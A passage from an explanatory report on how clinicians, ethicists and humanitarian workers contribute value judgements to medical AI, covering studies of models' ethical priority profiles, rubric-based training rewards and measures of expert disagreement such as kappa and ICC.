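The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Each Δ is option 1's tag minus option 2's tag, so it is positive when option 1 does better on that principle. A doctor who keeps choosing the option that does better on autonomy, whatever it costs on the other principles, ends up with a large w_A. A second formula turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100%:

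share of a principle = e^(w / 0.262) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all four principles

The researchers chose 0.262 by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and checking which setting recovered those priorities best. The table gives the results for the pooled physicians, the two physicians with the highest and lowest shares for autonomy, and four of the 12 AI models in the study.

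| Who chose | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with the highest autonomy share | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Physician with the lowest autonomy share | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
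| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

As a group, the physicians gave autonomy the largest share, 50% larger than beneficence's, but the percentages make their preference look stronger than it was. Suppose option 1 promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, option 2 does the reverse, and the other two principles are not involved. When worked backwards from the pooled shares, the formula predicts that only about 56% of physicians would choose option 1.

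The estimates for individual physicians are rougher still, because each comes from only 50 yes-or-no choices. Only 11 of the 25 physicians had priorities that were statistically distinguishable from equal weights. The pooled figures also depend on the method. An alternative model that estimated each physician's weights together with a group average still ranked autonomy first, but put it at 55.8% and justice at 5.0%.

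### Consistent models and divided doctors

Chandak and colleagues put each case to each of the 12 models ten times in January 2026 and measured how much the answers varied. Their measure, decision entropy, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the proportion of answers that favour one option. It is 0 when all ten answers agree, about 0.47 when nine do, and 1 when they split five to five. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, which means that they gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. Models also did not become noticeably less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

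The comparison is between one model answering ten times and 25 doctors answering once each. It shows that repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for a panel. It does not show that models are more rigid than people, because an individual doctor asked the same question ten times might well be as consistent as a model.

Differences between the models were large, as the table suggests, and the researchers found no evidence that the 12 models varied less as a group than the 25 physicians. Eight of the 12 were no further from the pooled physicians than the range that covered 95% of individual physicians. This standard is lenient, because a model can meet it and still be further from the pooled physicians than most individual physicians are. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, had autonomy shares between 6.1% and 12.8%. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which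 the researchers tested in July 2026, had an autonomy share of 12.0%, about twice that of GPT 5.2, and its overall profile fell just inside the physicians' range. A hospital that updates its model may therefore change the values behind the model's advice.

These profiles leave out much of what decides a particular case. GPT 5.2's shares imply that it would choose autonomy about 22% of the time in the clash between autonomy and beneficence described above. But its answer to a given case rarely changed, so something other than the average weight of the two principles must usually determine the answer. The details of the patient's situation are an obvious candidate, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not measure how priorities change with context.

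The researchers tested whether the wording of a case mattered. Three models departed from their usual answer in about 3% of trials when they were given the same text again, and in fewer than 9% when the researchers paraphrased the morally important sentences. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for example by having a patient prefer the other treatment, raised the figure to 23%. So the models responded to the values in a case, but they usually kept their recommendation even after the reversal.

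A clinician grading the models' explanations could easily miss this consistency. The models typically discussed the principles on both sides before making a recommendation, covering 86% of the relevant ones on average. Favoring balanced discussion would therefore reward what the models already do, and would have little effect on which patients get a feeding tube.

### How far to trust the profiles

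The panel is the study's most obvious weakness. Its members are all doctors from one country, recruited mainly through academic medical centres and willing to give up an hour without pay. The cases are in English and rule out much of what a good doctor would do in practice, such as talking to the family again, asking a colleague or proposing a short trial of treatment. A humanitarian worker or an ethicist might object to the two options before choosing between them, and VALUEPRISM would not record the objection.

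Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags on average. They had all helped to construct or approve the cases, so outsiders might agree even less. In 83% of their disagreements, one physician thought an option promoted or violated a principle and another thought the principle was not involved. Much less often, one thought an option promoted a principle and the other thought it violated that principle.

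This matters because the tags determine what a choice counts as evidence of. When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the new tags, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles, and only six kept the same top principle. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The evidence that GPT-5.2 is unusually far from these physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 puts nonmaleficence first. Some caution is also needed because GPT-5.2 wrote the first drafts of cases it was later tested on, and OpenAI partly funded the research.

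In the Harvard Gazette interview, Kohane said the Human Values Project had found that American doctors care much more about patient autonomy than their peers in East Asia, South America and Central Europe. He suggested that medical education or fear of malpractice lawsuits might explain the difference. AI models favoured autonomy much less, and on average they agreed more with doctors elsewhere than with American ones. Kohane gave no figures, so the size of these differences is unclear.

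If he is right, the gap between VALUEPRISM's physicians and some of the models partly reflects differences between American doctors and doctors elsewhere. A developer who trained a model to match the American panel might move it further from doctors in Seoul or São Paulo. Doctors in different countries may also mean different things by "autonomy". In much of East Asia, families often share in medical decisions, and a doctor there who consults a patient's son before telling her the diagnosis may not think he is overriding anyone, though an American physician might well tag the same case as a violation of autonomy.

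### One word for several kinds of fairness

In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024) reviewed 115 papers on values in medical AI, found 44 conflicts between values and distinguished three types. A personal conflict is between two things the same person wants, such as freedom and safety for someone with dementia who uses a navigation aid. An interpersonal conflict arises when people rank values differently. In a definitional conflict, people use the same word for different things. For example, one group may define health as the absence of disease and another as the ability to pursue one's most important goals.

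People are especially likely to disagree about what justice means. The six clinicians and two humanitarian workers on the triage panel could all say they chose the just response, but the clinicians would mean getting the most benefit from the seat, while the humanitarian workers would mean giving it to whoever needs it most. VALUEPRISM has only one tag for justice, so it cannot distinguish the two meanings.

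*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas in the care of rare diseases, where treatments can cost more than $2 million a dose and there may be little evidence that they work. The paper divided justice into four kinds: giving priority to the greatest need, correcting for disadvantage, distributing resources equally and producing the most benefit overall. As in VALUEPRISM, the models were given two defensible options and no labels.

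When a case offered an option representing justice, each of the 11 models chose it between 57% and 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle. Most of these choices reflected equal distribution, and fewer reflected need or disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues worry that models may give too little weight to how ill a patient is. That would put the models at odds with both the clinicians and the humanitarian workers on the triage panel, who would not give every patient an equal claim to a seat on a plane.

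No doctors answered these cases, so the study cannot show that models give equality more weight than doctors do. In the rare-disease cases, Claude 4 Sonnet chose justice about 69% of the time, whereas in VALUEPRISM justice had a share of only 5.1% for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different versions and measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a model's apparent priorities depend heavily on the cases it is given. The same is probably true of people, so a developer who tests a panel only on end-of-life decisions may learn little about how its members would ration an expensive drug.

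The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. Zhao and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's GPT models only, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was, as when a committee was. The researchers call this an authority bias and fear that models will reinforce whatever perspective an institution already has.

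A less worrying explanation is that committees mostly appeared in the cases about justice, which produced 324 responses to committee decisions but only 27 to decisions by medical teams and six to decisions by individuals. Autonomy was therefore more likely to compete with justice when a committee was deciding, and justice was the principle that models chose most often anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change who decides while keeping the rest of the case the same.

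Even if the effect is real, it need not be a mistake. An ethics committee allocating scarce drugs arguably should think about other patients more than a patient choosing her own treatment does. The surgeon and the triage officer differ for the same reason. But the effect would mean that a panel member's answer may depend on the role a case assigns her as well as on her profession. A developer comparing professions should therefore give them all the same role.

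### Direct comparisons between groups

Few researchers have put the same allocation questions to people inside and outside medicine. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (2016), Krütli and colleagues asked general practitioners, medical students, other health professionals and lay people to rate the fairness of rules for allocating donor organs, hospital beds in an epidemic and joint replacements. Lay people gave their highest ratings to treating the sickest first and to waiting lists, and their answers were similar in all three situations. General practitioners gave higher ratings than lay people did to choosing patients by prognosis, and their ratings varied more from one situation to another.

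On the evacuation flight, the general practitioners' regard for prognosis would tend to favour response A, and the lay people's rule would favour response C. This difference gives some support to the idea that clinical training makes people pay more attention to who will benefit, but it doesn't prove it, since people who choose to become doctors may differ from others before their training. The survey did not compare ethicists or aid workers as separate groups.

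Lay people may weigh considerations that professional principles are meant to exclude. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models questions that Chan and colleagues had earlier put to human participants. In these questions, two patients need a kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. People and models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random.

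The models' answer is closer to humanitarian impartiality, which sets priority by need alone, regardless of blame. A developer who added members of the public to the panel to make it more representative might therefore teach a model to penalise smokers. Some would see that as democratic, and others as the prejudice that professional ethics exists to restrain. Hosseini and colleagues compared models with human participants in general and did not compare professions, so their results do not show how doctors or aid workers would have answered.

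No published study appears to have asked clinicians, ethicists and humanitarian workers to judge the same AI responses, so nobody can say how the average difference between these professions compares with the differences within them. Differences within a profession could be considerable, since the estimated share for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81% among 25 American physicians.

Such a study would need many more people than a typical panel has. Suppose 60% of clinicians and 40% of humanitarian workers prefer response A. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a single case, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need nearly 100 people from each profession. The triage panel's six clinicians and two humanitarian workers are far too few. Using many cases would help only up to a point, because it would not make the panel members more typical of their professions.

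HealthManagement.org's *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises a 2026 proposal by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues to have different groups answer a large library of cases that put values in conflict. Each clinical AI system would then carry a label showing whose answers it tends to match. A hospital might learn that a model usually sides with the majority of insurers and against the majority of patients. The article illustrates why this matters with the case of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer might recommend waiting, and both recommendations would be medically defensible.

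Many of the people behind the proposal also produced the existing evidence. According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane led the work on labels, and he also co-authored VALUEPRISM and the rare-disease study. Independent teams have not yet confirmed much of what these projects report. The groups that would answer the cases include clinicians, patients, ethicists, insurers, public health experts and policy makers, but not humanitarian workers.

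## What panel members write and how it becomes training signal

A doctor who disagrees with a colleague about the evacuation flight can explain why and answer questions, but when she sits on a panel, training uses only what she writes or clicks. The response format the developer chooses therefore determines how much of her reasoning is recorded. The table shows what five common formats might look like in the evacuation case.

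| Form | What a clinician might supply | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal response | A full answer to the staff member's question | Which parts are essential, and which other answers would be acceptable |
| Rating | "Response A: 8 out of 10" | Her reasons, and what she means by an 8 |
| Preference comparison | "A is better than B" | Her reasons, and how much better A is |
| Rubric | "+7 if the response states the medical risk" | Anything she did not foresee |
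| Written principle | "Explain the risks before recommending a transfer" | How she would apply it to this patient, and what should override it |

### Ideal responses, ratings and comparisons

Writing an ideal response takes the most work and gives a panel member the most freedom. She could propose a lottery for the seat even if the developer hadn't thought of it. The model usually learns to imitate her answer word by word, so training gives her incidental wording as much weight as the sentence she considered essential.

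*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can learn by imitation. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each of 3,000 medical questions, guided by a clinician's ideal answer and a rubric, and the researchers trained a small model to imitate these answers. The model's score on those questions rose from about 41% to 52%, but it made no lasting progress on 2,000 questions it had not seen. This suggests that a model can memorise a few thousand good answers without learning what made them good. The result is weak evidence about the quality of the doctors' own answers, because the model was copying GPT-5.1's.

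Ratings are much quicker to give, and training can use them directly as rewards or fit a reward model that predicts them. But people use scales differently. Suppose a clinician gives response A 6 out of 10 and response C 3, while a humanitarian worker gives A 4 and C 10. Each prefers a different response, but C has the higher average, 6.5 against 5, because the humanitarian worker used more of the scale. She may care more about the case or simply mark more emphatically, and the ratings alone can't distinguish the two.

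A preference comparison avoids this problem by recording only which response is better. But the clinician might prefer A to B because B gets a survival rate wrong, because A is shorter or because she thinks the seat should go to whoever will benefit most. The reward model has to infer which of these reasons mattered from patterns across many comparisons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

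Comparisons by doctors contain information that comparisons by ordinary users lack. Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two AI answers and a record of which one a user had preferred, and asked three physicians to choose again. The physicians matched the user's choice only 60–64% of the time. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the other 44.8%, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. The researchers kept the majority's choice, which made a two-to-one preference look the same as a unanimous one.

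### Rubrics and the exchange rate between professions

Rubrics let panel members give some of their reasons. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a test OpenAI built with 262 physicians and released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians. Each has its own rubric, because a detail that is vital in one answer may be irrelevant in another. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria in all, nearly ten per conversation.

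An AI model, GPT-4.1, grades each response by deciding whether it meets each criterion. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions on 34 criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 of these judgements, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

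HealthBench's rubrics come from one profession. If several professions contribute to the same rubric, its points also determine how far meeting one profession's concern can make up for failing to meet another's. Suppose the triage panel writes three criteria for a response about moving a patient to the airstrip. The clinician's criterion awards 7 points for stating the medical risk, the ethicist's awards 5 for asking what the patient wants, and the humanitarian worker's deducts 8 for sending the patient through an unsafe area. A response can earn at most 12 points.

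| Response | States the risk (+7) | Asks the patient (+5) | Unsafe area (−8) | Points out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 7 |

Response 1 earns 7 − 8 = −1. The points for stating the risk offset most of the penalty for the dangerous route, and Response 2 more than offsets that penalty by also asking the patient. The points therefore determine how much one profession's concerns count against another's, though nobody on the panel agreed to that weighting. Each member chose the points for her own criterion, and the humanitarian worker may have thought that no amount of good communication could excuse the route.

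The exchange rate affects what the model learns. Gunjal and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both used GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The four responses in the table average 3.75 points, so Response 2, with 4 points, would become slightly more likely even though it sends the patient through the unsafe area.

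If the humanitarian worker had deducted 13 points instead of 8, Responses 1 and 2 would have scored −6 and −1, both below the new average of 1.25, so training would have discouraged them. But she could deduct that much only if the scale allowed it, so the developer who chooses the scale also limits how strongly anyone can object. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, physicians revised rubrics drafted by an AI model, with weights that could range from −20 to +20. Ethicists working on *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, had to stay between −3 and +3. Its rubrics have 23 criteria on average, so even a flaw that an ethicist considered critical would typically lower a response's score by only about 6%.

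### Rubrics as rewards

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria to test models, but the criteria can also be used to train them. Gunjal and colleagues demonstrated this by training copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in different ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing them on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
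| An AI judge's ratings | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's ratings, made with a reference answer to hand | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that an AI wrote with a reference answer to hand | 35.9% |

Good answers were far more useful for comparison than as examples to copy. The clinicians' rubrics worked well, but no better than those an AI had written from reference answers. The gap is too small to show that the AI's rubrics were better. A developer might be able to ask doctors for answers and have an AI write the rubrics, but a good medical answer may show its author's knowledge more clearly than her values. For example, an ideal response that recommends the feeding tube doesn't show how much its author weighed the woman's refusal.

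The test also favours rubric-trained models, since it grades responses against the kind of criteria they had learned to meet. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that testing on HealthBench questions amplified the gains. Models trained on rubrics from another set of medical questions still scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on an AI judge's unaided ratings.

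The simplest way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria a response meets and divide by the total:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also rewarded responses for avoiding errors, with a weight of 0.9. They got better results overall by showing an AI judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The three rubric results in the table come from this second method. With it, nobody can look up how much a clinician's criterion counts relative to a humanitarian worker's, because the judge weighs them afresh for every response.

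In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked each criterion's importance for the judge. The score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels had not helped. Doctors may want a good medical answer to meet nearly all the criteria, which would make the weights much less important than when the available responses force a choice between criteria, as in the evacuation example.

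An AI judge also makes mistakes, and the model learns from them. Lyu and colleagues chose a judge that gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of criteria, so the two disagreed on about one in eight. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure called vacuous credit, in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion to a response that lacks the required information or action. A response that tells staff to "respect the patient's wishes" might earn the ethicist's 5 points without telling them to ask the patient anything. If it did, training would teach the model to use the phrase. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which also trains medical models on AI-written criteria, warns that errors by the criteria's author or the judge can reinforce unsafe responses.

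Long answers have an advantage too, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* notes this tendency in HealthBench and similar tests. Deductions for bad content could offset the advantage, but fewer than one in ten of *MoReBench*'s criteria have negative weights. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score that adjusts for length, and *MedRealMM* has criteria that limit length. A developer who trains on rubrics without a similar correction may produce a model that mentions every profession's concern but makes its recommendation hard to find.

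### From rubrics to written principles

Each rubric covers only one question, so writing enough of them for training is expensive. Lyu and colleagues reduced the cost by having GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each of their 7,034 questions, based on the two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician then suggested changes and another checked the result, repeating this until they agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

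The project involved 111 physicians and took 632 hours at $24 an hour, about $15,200 in total. The work averaged a little over five minutes per question. If those hours cover the three comparisons as well as the review and the check, physicians spent about a minute on each task, which leaves little time to notice what a plausible draft has left out.

The results suggest that the physicians' edits mattered less than their comparisons and GPT-5.1's drafting. On the hardest HealthBench questions, a small model scored 5.2% before training, 21.2% after training on the draft rubrics and 22.9% after training on the edited ones. The edits helped more across all of HealthBench, raising the score from 46.9% to 51.0%. But on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained on the unedited drafts scored 85.3%, compared with 81.7% for the model trained on the edited rubrics. These are single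 results from one small model, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in the rubrics and worked with physicians to turn them into 119 principles. Each principle applies to a type of situation, defined by how urgent it is, how much is uncertain, whether the user is a professional and what the user wants. For example, when a serious problem is possible but not certain, the model should explain this calmly and give next steps in order, including when and where to seek care.

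A principle must be turned into a judgement about a particular response before it can be used as a reward in training. To do this, GPT-5.1 selected the principles relevant to each question, about 23 on average, and wrote a rubric from them. Training with these rubrics raised the score on the hardest HealthBench questions to 24.4%, and adding 16,872 questions for which no physician had written or checked a rubric raised it to 27.2%. Experts can therefore cover many more questions in the same amount of time by writing principles than by writing rubrics.

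The drawback is that experts no longer see how the model applies their judgement. A search for recurring patterns will probably miss a concern that one physician raised about one unusual case. Principles can also conflict. Under another of the 119 principles, the model should follow a layperson's instructions on length, but someone with chest pain might ask for a one-sentence answer, which has no room for ordered next steps. The AI that writes the rubric decides which principle takes priority, and no physician reviews its decision.

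### OpenAI's mental health clinicians

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI combined several forms of input from clinicians. More than 170 physicians and psychologists, from a network of nearly 300 who had practised in 60 countries, helped improve how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. Each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models and giving general advice.

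Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses in serious situations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 42% fewer for emotional reliance on AI, and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians' agreement on which responses were undesirable ranged from 71% to 77%.

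These are OpenAI's own figures, and they compare responses to conversations the company selected because they were difficult. OpenAI reported the reductions without the underlying rates, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the clinicians' contributions.

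OpenAI also wrote the guides that define ideal and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies and which work much like written principles. It says it used them to teach the model and measure its performance, and that outside experts reviewed the definitions. The clinicians could therefore object to a definition, but OpenAI decided what to show them and what to do with their objections. It does not say whether it trained the model on the clinicians' ideal responses, but it did use their ratings to check the finished model.

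### Ethicists and humanitarian workers as testers

Most published work with ethicists and humanitarian workers uses their input only to test models. A poor result may prompt the developer to change the model, but the testers' judgements do not directly make any response more likely.

For *MoReBench*, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Nearly two-thirds had doctorates and more than half were from the United States. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, which another expert reviewed. Most criteria concern how a model reasons, for example whether it identifies the people affected and explains how it weighs their interests. The 2025 models that *MoReBench* tested met roughly four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on integrating conflicting considerations.

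The project also checked whether its rubrics favoured one side. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets had average rubric scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result suggests that ethicists who disagree about what to do can still agree on what makes a good argument. If a developer trained the evacuation model on such a rubric, the model might learn to argue well for any of the patients, but the rubric would not determine which one it recommended.

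For each dilemma in a smaller set of 150, experts wrote criteria based on one of five ethical theories, so a utilitarian rubric rewards only utilitarian reasoning. Models averaged about 65% on utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, and 57–58% on virtue ethics and on a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreements. Separate rubrics avoid the need to weigh the theories against each other, but a developer who trained on all five would still have to decide when the model should use each one.

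For *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) consulted five humanitarian experts, four from UNICEF and one from Data Friendly Space, an organisation that develops AI tools for aid work. Their system summarises news and aid documents about a crisis by generating questions, answering them with citations and assembling the answers into a report. The experts wanted questions that were urgent, concrete and non-political. The researchers put this advice into the instructions for the model that writes the questions. They also used it in a filter, where another model discarded questions that were vague, too political, about the wrong country or not about current needs.

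No model was trained on the experts' advice, so their influence lasts only as long as the instructions do. A developer can change instructions in minutes, and aid workers can read them and object, which is harder with a reward model. Three experts rated 150 of the questions that passed the filter. On average they considered 84% important, but one considered only 67% important and another 94.5%. Most of the experts who ranked the final reports preferred them to those of two other systems, though a panel of five from two organisations cannot represent aid workers in general.

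For *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts in human rights, a field close to humanitarian work, to check scenarios about the right to water and questions on the relevant law. The reviewers were unpaid, and so many dropped out that three scenarios received no ratings. The four models in this pilot answered between 34% and 58% of the questions correctly. Human rights lawyers' answers are a poor substitute for those of aid workers, because the lawyers ask who has violated an obligation, a question that an aid worker committed to neutrality may avoid.

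The filter in the situation-report system discards questions that focus on political causes or blame, which suits an organisation that values neutrality. It might discard a question about which armed group is stopping food convoys in Sudan, although a logistics officer may need the answer to plan a route and an MSF coordinator may want to make it public.

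## How much experts disagree and why

The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's mental health responses for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on which ones were undesirable. Two people who graded the responses without reading them would also agree on many by chance, so researchers usually correct for this. After that correction, some studies of clinicians judging AI responses show strong agreement and others show hardly any.

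### From a percentage to a measure of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two physicians each pass 77% of responses at random. They both pass the same response 59% of the time (0.77 × 0.77) and both fail it 5% of the time (0.23 × 0.23), so they agree on about 65% of responses without reading any. Cohen's kappa shows how far real graders get beyond that level:

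kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The 77% is the rate at which HealthBench's physicians said that a response met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so raw agreement was about 77.5%. That gives

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The physicians therefore got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

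The same calculation cannot be done for the mental health responses, because OpenAI did not publish the share that clinicians considered undesirable. The table shows how much the result depends on that share.

| Share of verdicts that were "undesirable" | Agreement by chance | Kappa if raw agreement is 71% | Kappa if raw agreement is 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
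| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI called the reliability "fair", which means 0.21 to 0.40 on one common scale (Landis and Koch) and 0.40 to 0.59 on another (Cicchetti). OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so its clinicians may well have found fault with a large share of the responses, which would point to the upper rows. But the published figures are also compatible with agreement not far above chance.

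Kappa can mislead too, when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). The small model was usually wrong, so physicians would often have agreed by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. A developer should therefore publish raw agreement, kappa and the share of responses that passed.

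Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and to several kinds of scale. It compares the disagreement that graders actually show with the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled among the responses:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the proportion of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

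ICC = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + variance between graders + remaining variance)

An ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses, and the other 73% comes from differences between graders, inconsistency and everything else. The ICC also falls when all the responses are about equally good, because there is less real variation. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about clinicians' rankings of clinical notes, where agreement drops automatically when most notes score well. A low ICC may therefore mean that graders have different standards or that the responses differed little in quality.

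### Where HealthBench's physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed in HealthBench. They analysed 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained another 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

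The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses that physicians may agree about, as when one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it. The kappa of 0.36 implies that two graders share roughly 36% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounts for 16 points of this, so other features of the case account for about 20. The remaining variation, around 60%, comes from physicians reacting differently to the same case or judging inconsistently.

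Removing harsh graders would not have solved the problem. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But the small effect of individual physicians measures only their general strictness, so they may still have had different philosophies. A physician who was strict about emergencies and lenient about tone could pass the same proportion of responses as a colleague who was the reverse, and the two could still disagree often.

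Medical specialty explained little of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 21% of cases in family medicine, 24% in emergency medicine and 25% in ophthalmology, and no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly. The researchers also could not reliably predict disputes from simple features such as the length of a response. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

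Missing information was a better clue. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

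Physicians can agree about a response even when the medicine is unsettled, perhaps because they all want the response to admit the uncertainty. When facts about the patient are missing, each physician has to make assumptions. One might picture a healthy 30-year-old with a headache and another a frail 80-year-old on blood thinners, and they would reasonably want different advice. Physicians can also disagree when the response itself leaves something unsaid. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions about Chinese medical models. The groups' sharpest disagreements often involved plausible responses that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or how to follow up.

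The HealthBench result is a correlation, and conversations that lack context may differ from the rest in other ways too. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would probably remain even with the missing facts. Genuine medical ambiguity also differs from a conflict of values. The physicians who answered the VALUEPRISM cases read identical facts and still split widely over what to do.

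No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas think such inconsistency could plausibly account for 20–40% of the unexplained variation.

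### Three psychiatrists and their philosophies

Framework disagreement is disagreement that comes from different professional philosophies rather than from error or missing information. The most direct evidence of it comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which a mostly Stanford-based team presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Three psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations practised with a rubric for 90 minutes and discussed their differences. Each then independently rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, scoring every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

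Agreement was poor on all eight criteria, by Cicchetti's scale, which counts any ICC below 0.40 as poor. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of AI) to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 for all the ratings together.

Averaging the ratings makes them look more reliable. For the average of k graders, the formula is

reliability of the average = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

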